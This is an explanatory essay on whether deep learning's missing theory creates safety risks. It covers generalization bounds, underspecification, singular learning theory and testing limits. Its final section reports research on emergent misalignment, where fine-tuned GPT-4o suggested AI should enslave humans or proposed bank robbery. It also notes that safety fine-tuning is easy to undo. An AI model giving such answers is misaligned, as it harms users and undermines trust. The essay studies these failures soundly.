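# Does the lack of a theory of deep learning create safety risks, and can theory guide safer changes to networks?

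## What is missing when deep learning is said to lack a theory?

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples. Engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and use a training procedure to change those numbers until the network does well on a large collection of data. They don't write the rules for telling a cat from a dog or continuing a sentence. Image classifiers and large language models are both built this way.

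No one can fully explain why deep learning methods work as well as they do. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that the methods came largely from trial and error and concede that theory has little role in the field's daily practice. Whether this is a safety problem depends partly on what one wants a network to do reliably. Training can fail, a network that trained without trouble can lose accuracy on inputs that are unusual or have been tampered with, and an accurate network can still behave in ways that harm people. A theory might help with one of these problems but not the others.

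### How training works

A neural network turns an input, such as the color values of an image, into an output, such as the label "cat", through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The results go to the next layer. Engineers choose the arrangement of layers, called the architecture, before training. The weights, also called parameters, start out random, and training adjusts them.

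Training needs a number to reduce. This is the training loss, which measures how badly the network does on its training data. For an image classifier the loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the correct label; for a language model, when it gives a low probability to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly (the gradient) and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

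new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its loss is (w − 3)², which is lowest when w is 3. If w starts at 0, the gradient, 2(w − 3), is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves w to 0.6 and the loss drops from 9 to 5.76. Further steps bring w closer to 3. With a learning rate of 1.1, the first step would move w to 6.6, which is farther from 3 than where it started, and every later step would overshoot by more. Real training applies the same rule to all the weights at once, usually with a small random batch of examples at each step (hence "stochastic" gradient descent). The learning rate, the batch size and the number of layers are hyperparameters, settings that people choose and training does not adjust.

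People train a classifier to a low loss so that it will work on pictures that weren't in the training data. Generalization is how a trained network behaves on such new inputs. To measure it, engineers hold back some of the data as a test set and check the finished network on it. The generalization gap is the difference between the error on the training data and the error on new data. A test set only measures performance on the kinds of inputs it contains, so a good test score is much weaker evidence under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in training.

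Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value, a level of access that most sciences lack. They attribute the difficulty of building a theory to complexity. The rule for one training step is a line of algebra, but nobody can work out on paper where training will end up after a very large number of steps, with billions of interacting weights and data that has no simple description.

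### Explanation, prediction, guarantee

A theory of deep learning would use stated principles to explain, predict or guarantee what training produces. People who complain that no such theory exists often have only one of these goals in mind, so it helps to distinguish them.

An explanation would show why gradient descent tends to find weights that also work on new data, out of the countless settings that fit the training data. A prediction would give some property of a network, such as its test error, before the network is trained. A guarantee would be a proof that the network's error or behavior stays within a stated limit under stated assumptions.

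Explanations, predictions and guarantees can each exist without the others. Researchers can forecast the average loss of a large language model quite well without knowing why the forecast works. They can fully explain the training of certain simplified networks that nobody would deploy. They can also prove guarantees that are true but too loose to rule out any outcome. An explanation would help people choose a repair, and a prediction would help them prepare for a new system. Only a guarantee would rule out a failure, and only where its assumptions hold.

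### Why the older guarantees fail

Statistical learning theory, whose central theorem dates from 1971, does provide guarantees for learning systems. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces the theory with the problem of choosing mangoes at a market. A buyer has recorded the color and softness of every mango she has tried, so each one is a point in a square, and she wants a rule that separates the good from the bad. If she allows herself only straight lines, a line that sorts a large batch correctly will probably sort new mangoes well too, because most arrangements of good and bad fruit can't be separated by a straight line. If she allows curves of any shape, some curve will fit the batch whatever the mangoes were like, so a perfect fit is no evidence about the next mango.

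The theory turns this intuition into a theorem about the capacity of a class of rules, which is how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data. One measure of capacity, the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is three. If the capacity is finite and there are enough training examples, then with high probability the generalization gap is small for every rule in the class at once, including the one that training picks. Lower capacity gives a tighter limit on the gap. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this as the mathematical backing for a version of Occam's razor, in which one chooses from a simple class to be sure of generalizing.

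For neural networks the class contains every function that some setting of the weights can produce, and that class is enormous. In the classical result, as *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks* summarizes it (the 2021 paper's appendix on classical approaches), the gap is at most of the order of the square root of the VC dimension divided by the number of examples. The VC dimension of a network is typically at least as large as its number of weights, as Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, observe. Leaving out constants and finer terms, one gets a simplified bound:

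gap between training and test error ≤ about √(parameters / examples)

For a network with 10 million parameters and 50,000 training images, the ratio is 200 and its square root is about 14. An error rate is between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1, and a limit of 14 holds for every network, including one that guesses at random. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a guarantee that a network will misread fewer than 500% of new handwritten digits. The 10-million-parameter network would need 10 million training images to bring the simplified bound down to 1, and a billion to bring it down to 0.1.

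Dziugaite and Roy calculate that on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a first layer of just 72 fully connected units is enough to make the classical bound vacuous. More refined bounds, which depend on the size of the weights or on how far examples lie from the decision boundary, are also vacuous for networks of ordinary size.

The theorem also assumes that the training examples and all future inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. Even a tight bound would therefore give no guarantee under distribution shift or against an attacker who designs inputs to fool the network.

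### The random-label experiment

A simple experiment made it much harder to believe that the classical bounds are merely loose and that more careful mathematics would tighten them. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They replaced every training label with a random one, so a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck" and no rule connected pictures to labels. They then trained ordinary networks on the relabelled images without changing the architecture, the learning rate or any other setting.

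The networks fit the random labels almost as easily as the true ones, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. A small version of the image-recognition network Inception, with 1,649,402 weights, reached 100% training accuracy on both kinds of labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, which is chance level for ten classes, after training on the random ones. The networks still fit the training data when Zhang and colleagues replaced the pictures with random noise. On ImageNet, a far larger collection, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million images with random labels from 1,000 categories.

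The table below compares the measured gaps with the simplified bound for the four networks trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization (techniques that discourage overly complicated solutions). "MLP" stands for multilayer perceptron, a plain network without the other two networks' special structure for images.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Simplified bound on the gap | Measured gap, true labels | Measured gap, random labels |
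|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 | 5.7 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| AlexNet | 1.39 | 5.3 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1.74 | 5.9 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1.21 | 4.9 | 0.49 | 0.89 |

A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples is the same for true and random labels. It must be at least 0.90 to cover the gap with random labels, so it cannot explain the gap of 0.14 with true labels. Better constants would not change that. The same objection applies to Rademacher complexity, a more refined measure based on how well a class of functions can fit random labels, because it is near its maximum for networks like these. It also applies to uniform stability, which measures how much the outcome of training depends on any single example, regardless of the labels. The first bound also fails to rank the architectures correctly, since Inception and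 the three-layer MLP have nearly the same number of weights but very different gaps.

Regularization was the other traditional explanation for why networks generalize. On CIFAR-10, Inception scored 89.05% on the test set when trained with random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, and 85.75% with neither. Regularization helped, but the network achieved most of its generalization without it. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labeling of n examples with d input values each. For 50,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in their Inception network. Networks of practical size therefore have far more capacity than they need to memorize their training data, so something other than limited capacity must lead them to solutions that generalize.

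Researchers still disagree about what that something is. A popular answer is that gradient descent prefers simple solutions among all those that fit perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this answer gets undeserved credibility from its resemblance to the classical theorem. That theorem concerned the simplicity of a class of rules, whereas the newer accounts call a single trained network simple because of properties such as small weights or a short description. No theorem connects these properties to good performance on new data in the way the old one did. The preference may still be real and important, but their criticism means that "networks generalize because they find simple solutions" is at present closer to a hypothesis than an explanation, especially since theorists have not settled which notion of simplicity is right.

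Bounds have also improved. Dziugaite and Roy computed what they believed to be the first error bounds below 1 for networks with many more weights than training examples. Their bounds were for stochastic networks, whose weights are partly random, and they used PAC-Bayes, a method that takes the data into account. Later researchers obtained meaningful bounds for language models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA 2, but only after compressing or otherwise altering the models, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains. Those bounds hold for the altered versions and may not reveal much about the originals. The 2025 paper seeks bounds for unmodified networks. All of these results concern average error on familiar kinds of input, so they don't guarantee how a chatbot will respond to a request for help with a crime.

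### What theory exists now

Theorists have some results even though the classical bounds fail. Simon and thirteen colleagues, mostly at universities and research institutes, review work from roughly the past decade and argue that a science of training is taking shape. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion. They are advocates for their own field, which is a reason to discount their optimism somewhat, but they are also frank about what is missing. They point to five lines of evidence.

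Some simplified networks can be solved with pencil and paper. Removing the nonlinear functions between the layers leaves a deep linear network, whose whole course of training has an exact solution under suitable starting conditions. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later, and ordinary networks often do something similar. Another simplification treats the network's output as if it depended linearly on its weights, which lets theorists accurately predict its error on new data. But a network of this kind never forms new internal features (patterns of activity that stand for something, such as a concept), and it often needs much more data than an ordinary network.

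Theorists also study limits, in which they let some quantity grow to infinity, much as physicists derive the gas laws for infinitely many particles and apply them to a finite balloon. When the number of units per layer, called the width, goes to infinity, the network's behavior depends on how strongly its output is scaled down. If the output is scaled by one over the square root of the width, the internal features barely change during training, which researchers call the lazy regime. If it is scaled by one over the width, the features do change, which they call the rich regime. Trial and error had not made it obvious that the choice of starting scale could decide whether a network learns features at all.

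The third line of evidence consists of regularities that experimenters found by measurement. One of them connects to the toy example above, in which gradient descent on a simple bowl-shaped loss overshoots by more at each step once the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. In real networks that train on all their data at each step, the curvature climbs during training until it reaches about that value and then hovers there, at what researchers call the edge of stability. Theorists can now explain fairly well why the curvature stops climbing. They can also show why it climbs in deep linear networks, but they can't yet explain the climb quantitatively in realistic ones.

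Neural scaling laws are the most consequential of these regularities. Within one family of architectures, the loss on test data falls along a power law as developers increase the size of the network, the amount of data or the amount of computation. Written for size alone, with the other two in ample supply, a power law has the form

L(N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

where L is the test loss, N is the number of weights, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to measurements. On a plot with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, so a developer can train a few small networks, extend the line and estimate the loss of a much larger one in advance. If b were 0.1, a value chosen here only for easy arithmetic, a network ten times as large would have about 79% of the loss.

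This is prediction in the full sense, and developers use it to decide how to spend their computing budgets, but it is not yet explanation. Simon and colleagues write that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law, and that no existing framework can reliably derive the exponent b for realistic cases without measuring it. The prediction is also narrow, because the loss is an average over a very large number of examples, and two networks can have the same average while making quite different mistakes. Developers can forecast how well a language model will predict text without knowing whether it will be able to find flaws in software or whether it will mislead its users. Simon and colleagues assign questions about a model's capabilities, personality and goals to a kind of psychology of models, which they place farthest from the mechanics they are building. They expect interpretability, the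 study of the internal computations of trained networks, to come between the two, as biology does between physics and psychology.

The fourth line consists of theories of hyperparameters. Some of these settings are linked. For example, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size while halving the number of steps often leaves the path of stochastic gradient descent nearly unchanged. Related work on network width lets developers tune some settings on a small network and reuse them on a large one.

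Finally, different systems show similar behavior. Diffusion models, which generate images by refining random noise, can produce nearly identical images from the same noise even when their architectures differ. As language models improve, their internal representations come to resemble those of vision models, although how strong the resemblance appears depends on how it is measured. This is encouraging for theorists because behavior shared by many different systems may have a simple common cause.

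Almost none of this work aims at guarantees. Simon and colleagues say that the emerging theory favors accurate predictions of the average case over rigorous bounds on the worst case. That choice is sensible for a young science and has probably made the progress possible. But attackers look for the worst case, and many safety concerns are about it. Simon and colleagues do list rigorous foundations for AI safety among their goals.

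### The alchemy dispute

Researchers argued in public about whether this lack of theory is acceptable well before language models made it a wide concern. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted a test-of-time award for a paper at NIPS, the field's main conference. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, he said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had produced real results, including metallurgy, glass-making and medications, but they had also believed that they could turn base metals into gold. He worried that systems built by such methods were entering healthcare and public debate, and he wanted to live in a society that relied on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge" instead.

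Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook and had done much to develop these networks, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that in the history of technology, the working device has almost always come before the theory: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics. Theorists have little reason to study a complicated phenomenon until someone has made it important.

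His second argument came from the history of his own field. He wrote that for more than ten years, most machine learning researchers neglected neural networks despite good experimental results, because nobody could prove that training them would converge. They worked instead on methods that had proofs, which he likened to looking for lost car keys under a street light while knowing they are somewhere else. This is a serious point against making guarantees a condition of research, because the demand for proofs held back deep learning itself.

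Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggested. Rahimi answered within hours that by rigor he meant "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun liked the idea but doubted that simple theorems specific to neural networks would always be available, since physicists have no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity either. Rahimi wrote a follow-up post, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), with Benjamin Recht, who had also worked on the random-label experiment. They said they wanted controlled experiments more than mathematics and did not want the field to slow down. They objected to trying things until something worked and offering that as the justification.

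They also described how the lack of understanding affects engineers. Practitioners adjust their architectures until gradient descent can fit them, so an optimizer that lowers the training error faster can make the test error worse. Changing only the order in which a computer adds numbers can lead training to a very different solution. A colleague traced one of their original examples to an ordinary software bug instead, which had rounded a setting of 0.999 to 1 and caused divisions by zero.

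Later commentators have tended to side with LeCun on the history. *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*, a 2021 column in Quanta Magazine, adds the example of ships, which people built and improved for millennia before anyone wrote down the equations of fluid motion. It treats alchemy itself as a useful forerunner of chemistry, but notes that alchemy promised far more than it delivered and warns against similar confidence in algorithms.

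The historical examples support LeCun's claim that invention need not wait for theory. They are much less relevant to Rahimi's concern, which was about relying on the inventions in hospitals and elections before there is a theory. Steam engines came before thermodynamics, but we can't infer from this how many of them failed, who was hurt, or whether a theory would have helped.

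## How could a missing theory lead to harm?

The argument that a missing theory is dangerous starts from how little of a trained network its developers specify. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give a careful version of it. Some of them work at Timaeus, a research group that develops the theory they recommend, so they aren't neutral, but most of their premises don't depend on that theory. With each premise written out, the argument runs as follows:

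1. Developers choose the architecture, the training data and the loss. They don't choose the algorithm that the network learns, meaning the internal procedure by which it turns inputs into outputs.
2. Several different algorithms can fit the same training data equally well.
3. Those algorithms can give different outputs on inputs unlike the training data.
4. Without a theory that connects data to algorithms, developers can tell the algorithms apart only by testing the finished network.
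5. Tests can't cover everything that the network will meet in use.

If all five are true, a network can pass every test and still do harm in use, and its developers have no sound way to estimate in advance how likely that is. The argument doesn't show that any particular network has learned something bad.

Few people dispute that developers control the algorithm only indirectly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that most current methods of alignment (getting an AI system to try to do what people want) act on the data. Developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers, or train it toward answers that human raters preferred, and hope that the right internal procedure forms. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare this to industrial chemistry, where engineers choose ingredients and conditions to get a product, except that AI engineers can predict little about their product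 beyond its test loss.

### Equal test scores, different behavior

Experiments can test whether several algorithms fit the same data and whether the differences between them matter. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) ran many such experiments, mostly at Google, for *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks with about the same score on held-out test data.

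D'Amour and colleagues introduce the idea with a model of an epidemic that has two unknown numbers: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal only that difference. Suppose the counts show growth of 0.1 a day. One modeler might fit them with β = 0.3 and D = 5, another with β = 0.15 and D = 20. Both fit equally well, but infections peak at about 6% of the population in the first forecast and about 30% in the second. In their simulations, the forecast peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the arbitrary value of D from which the fitting started.

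Underspecification is harder to catch than a flaw in the data, because two networks trained by the same procedure can have different defects. As an example of a flaw in the data, D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink predicted cancer in the training images, so any network trained on them would tend to pick it up, and testing one such network on unmarked skin would expose the problem for all of them.

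D'Amour and colleagues looked for it by training the same network many times, changing little more than the random seed, which sets arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. They checked that the copies had nearly equal test scores and then gave them stress tests, each a set of inputs designed to probe one kind of behavior. The table shows results for 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier first trained on many more images. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations across the copies, in percentage points.

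| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy | BiT: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in varied settings) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

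The seed made almost no difference to scores on standard pictures, but the ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on standard pictures did not reliably predict its score on corrupted ones, so a developer who picked the copy with the best test score would have been choosing more or less at random with respect to robustness. The larger networks performed far better on corrupted pictures, but their results still depended on the seed.

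In the same table, however, pixelation lowered the average accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies by 56 points, while individual copies typically differed from the average by two or three points. Most of the damage was therefore common to all the copies, and a stress test of any one would have revealed it. But D'Amour and colleagues note that changing the seed produces only some of the networks that a training procedure could return, so the spread among the copies probably understates how much those networks can differ.

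They found similar variation in systems closer to medical use. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in their random starting values at fine-tuning. Their accuracy varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the ten had almost identical calibration (how well a predicted probability matches the actual frequency of disease) on the four familiar camera types but differed on the fifth. Accuracy also varied more across copies of a skin-condition classifier within some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could explain most of this.

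D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 separate times. The 100 resulting networks all scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on a task of matching pronouns to nouns, but they varied much more in how heavily they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a network's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and was almost unrelated to the network's accuracy. In this case, the test scores didn't show how the networks differed in robustness or in stereotyping, which could harm people.

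Underspecification also occurs outside deep learning, which complicates the argument. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye from people's genes. Statisticians understand linear models thoroughly, yet these models performed about equally well on British test data while their performance varied widely on a "non-British" population. So a theory of deep learning wouldn't remove underspecification, but it could describe what the data leave undetermined. An epidemiologist can see from the equations that early case counts don't determine D, and so knows to measure it in patients. Nobody can yet list what the training data leave undetermined in a large neural network.

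### Would better data be enough?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that training could settle on an unintended algorithm even if developers collected more and better data until only the intended one gave the best fit. Their reasoning comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical framework that Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades for models, including neural networks, in which many settings of the weights can give the same result.

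Most of the theory describes Bayesian inference rather than gradient descent. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every possible setting of the weights and raises the probability of those that predict the data well, instead of looking for a single best setting. A region of settings can end up with a high probability because it contains some that fit extremely well, or because it contains a great many that fit fairly well.

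The local learning coefficient measures how plentiful the good settings are around a particular solution. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced it as a measure of a network's complexity. Consider a solution at the bottom of a valley in the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the bottom. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, roughly according to

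V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. (The exact definition, which *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) gives, includes a logarithmic factor.) If there is one weight and the loss is w², the settings within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the valley has a flatter floor and λ is only 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A low coefficient therefore means that few weights need precise values, and the theory counts such a solution as simple. Two networks with similar training loss can have different coefficients, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, so the coefficient can reveal a difference that the loss hides.

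For n training samples, the theory assigns each solution an approximate cost, and the solution with the lower cost has the higher probability:

cost ≈ n × loss + λ × log n

Now compare the intended solution, which fits the data best, with a shortcut that fits slightly worse but is simpler. The shortcut has the lower cost as long as

n / log n < difference in λ / difference in loss

Suppose the coefficients differ by 50 and the losses by 0.001. The right-hand side is then 50,000 and, with natural logarithms, the inequality holds up to about 670,000 samples. At 100,000 samples, the shortcut has a penalty of 100 for its worse fit and an advantage of about 576 for its simplicity. At a million samples, the penalty is 1,000 and the advantage is about 691, so the intended solution is favored.

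Because the loss is an average, rare mistakes raise it only slightly. A shortcut would raise the average loss by 0.001 if it added 1 to the loss on one example in a thousand and matched the intended solution on the rest. If the mistake affected only one example in 10,000, the shortcut would keep its advantage up to about 7.9 million samples. A dangerous answer to an unusual kind of request could easily be such a mistake.

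Developers could calculate how much data they needed if they knew both differences, but for a large model they know neither. Estimating the coefficient also takes a lot of compute, because the usual methods need many passes through the data, according to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025).

A wider gap separates this calculation from real training. Gradient descent follows one path through the space of weights and needn't end up where the Bayesian probability is highest, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge. The formula is itself an approximation for large n. To support applying the calculation to training, they cite a 2025 experiment by Carroll and colleagues with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The networks first approached a solution with a lower estimated coefficient and later moved to one with a higher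 coefficient. The Bayesian result would predict this shift if more training steps had the same effect as more samples.

In that experiment, however, the simpler solution generalized while the more complex one memorized the training tasks, so a bias toward simplicity helped. The bias becomes dangerous when the behavior people want is more complex than a shortcut that looks acceptable on most of the data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect this to be common in alignment because human values involve many edge cases and fine distinctions. That is plausible, but they don't measure it. Their calculation identifies one way good data could fail, but how often trained language models fail that way is still unknown.

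### How much testing would developers need?

Developers who can't infer the algorithm from the data have to test the network. Suppose they run n independent trials, with the same mix of situations as in real use, and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

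p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three hundred trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, and supporting a rate below one in a million requires 3 million such trials. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7 / n.

At a failure rate of one in a million, a chatbot that answered 100 million requests a day would fail about 100 times daily. Physical systems can face stricter standards. Dietterich (2025), a machine learning researcher, cites an acceptable risk of one death per 100 million hours for a truck on a freeway. To support that figure with road testing alone, a company would need 300 million hours without a death, which would take 1,000 trucks about 34 years of nonstop driving, and it would have to start over after any substantial change to the software.

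The rule is invalid when the trials don't represent real use. Suppose the tests leave out a kind of request that makes up one in a thousand in real use, and the network always fails on it. The developers could run 3 million trials without a failure and conclude that the failure rate is below one in a million, when it is actually one in a thousand. More trials of the same sort wouldn't help. Near-duplicates are also a problem, because 3 million rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 3 million independent trials. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests also doesn't apply to attacks, because attackers look for inputs on which the network fails.

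Testers can also look for specific weaknesses instead of sampling at random. They can compare a network's accuracy across groups of people, or corrupt its inputs, as D'Amour and colleagues did with pixelation. They can also change one detail of an input, such as the gender of a pronoun, and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Such tests can expose a weakness with far fewer trials than the 3/n rule would suggest. But passing them doesn't establish how often the network will fail in use, and testers only look for problems they have thought of. Success on one stress test is also poor evidence of success on another. When D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned their BERT copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scores on different stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated.

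CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, contrasts machine learning with aircraft and cars, where control theory has helped engineers guarantee that complex systems have an extremely low chance of failure. With such a theory, engineers can reason from tested cases to many untested ones. A theory of deep learning would need to let them do the same to make up for the limits of testing.

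### Is a theory necessary?

In his essay *The necessity of machine learning theory in mitigating AI risk*, Mikhail Belkin, a prominent machine learning theorist, calls a mathematical theory of deep learning a prerequisite for managing risk as society adopts AI widely. He finds it hard to see how anyone could control such complex systems, or counter them in adversarial situations, without understanding their principles. By theory he means finding quantities that people can measure precisely and describing their patterns mathematically, as physicists and engineers do; he isn't asking for rigorous theorems. *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today's AI systems?* (2023), by the AI company Imbue, quotes the essay's central passages.

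He also thinks the task is feasible. Because deep learning works on so many kinds of data, he attributes its success to fundamental patterns in data rather than to coincidences in each application. Belkin (2021) had already expressed hope for a general theory in a survey of interpolation, the exact fitting of training data.

Belkin's broad definition of theory makes his demand easier to meet, but it weakens the connection to safety. Scaling laws already fit the definition, and they don't show which algorithm a network has learned. A theory of Belkin's kind would reduce the risk only if its quantities tracked the behavior people worry about. Simon and colleagues give reasons to expect a theory to be useful for safety, which is easier to defend than Belkin's claim that risk management requires one. They think some regulation of AI will probably be necessary and that governments will struggle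 to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly. A theory could identify the variables that matter and give interpretability firmer foundations.

Developers may be able to keep shaping models' behavior by trial and error, without a theory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since machine learning reached its present capabilities with essentially no theory of how internal structure relates to generalization. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* offers some support, reporting that carefully designed, mathematically principled architectures have brought only marginal improvements, while engineering and scale have brought remarkable new capabilities. But existing theory didn't predict those capabilities, which is a reason for concern as well as a point in favor of engineering.

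Deployment also gives developers trials that they can't run in a laboratory. A popular model may receive 3 million requests in a day, and these are by definition representative of its current use. Developers can fix what goes wrong and release a new version. For many failures, such as a wrong answer about a film, this is a good way to make a product more reliable, and a theory might add little.

The empirical approach works less well when the first failure is a disaster or when users can't tell that anything has gone wrong. Users may never report a false medical answer to developers if it sounds right. Repairs can also have unexpected side effects, as in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow task leads to broad misbehavior. The approach therefore depends on failures being visible and recoverable, and past successes don't guarantee that they will be in more capable systems.

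Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues similarly reply that practical experience becomes a poor guide when people push a technology far beyond its normal conditions. Their example is steam engines running at ever higher pressures, a comparison Hoogland (2025) also draws in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. Advanced AI systems might change the world so much that they end up operating in conditions very different from those in their training data. There is already some evidence that alignment is fragile. Researchers have found that safety fine-tuning is easy to undo, which suggests to Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues that it makes only shallow changes to a model.

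This argument is a good reply to people who would rely on testing alone, but it doesn't show that developers can get the theory they need. *AI and World Models* (2026) claims that nobody can construct a theory of how a large network's weights produce its behavior. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think understanding is worth pursuing but concede that it may be impossible to understand networks as well as safety requires. People who share that doubt would put more effort into policy and into guardrails around deployed systems, such as limits on what a model can do without approval. Guardrails can reduce the damage from unpredicted failures, but developers still have to establish that they work. If a guardrail is itself a neural network, developers face the same problem in testing it.

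## Which AI failures did no theory foresee?

The case for a theory of deep learning would be stronger if AI systems had already failed in ways that such a theory could have predicted. For each failure, we can ask whether an existing theory predicted it, whether a better one could have, and whether ordinary testing caught it. Early on, researchers were surprised to find that tiny deliberate changes to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it. Most newer cases concern the behavior of language models, and researchers and companies have described several in enough detail to answer all three questions, at least roughly.

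### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's language models, on 6,000 coding tasks to make it write code with security flaws. It did so more than 80% of the time, as they intended. But it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of unrelated questions were misaligned, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the press release for the study's publication in Nature. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

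Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether any narrow fine-tuning would have this effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Only the wrong answers caused misalignment, and they did so in every area. In reply to a user who needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice generated suggestions to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, so the loss of that training can't fully explain it.

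But models may become misaligned even without training on wrong answers. *Position* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on odd but harmless preferences, such as unpopular taste in art. About 5.9% of one model's coherent answers were misaligned, as were 4.5% of another's, compared with about 4% in an earlier study that used deliberately flawed code. If this result holds up, bad training data is at best part of the explanation.

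No theory predicted emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have since offered two main explanations.

Wang and colleagues explain this misalignment as the model taking on a bad persona, one of many it learned to imitate in pretraining, which training on bad answers brings out. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's internal activity into many rarely active features. One feature, which they labelled "toxic persona", became more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

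Li and colleagues think the effect is ordinary generalization from the training data. They ran 822 questions through each model before fine-tuning it and measured how far the internal activity for each question lay from the average for the fine-tuning data. Another language model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for "evilness". Questions closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the original models' answers, the correlation was only about −0.07. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

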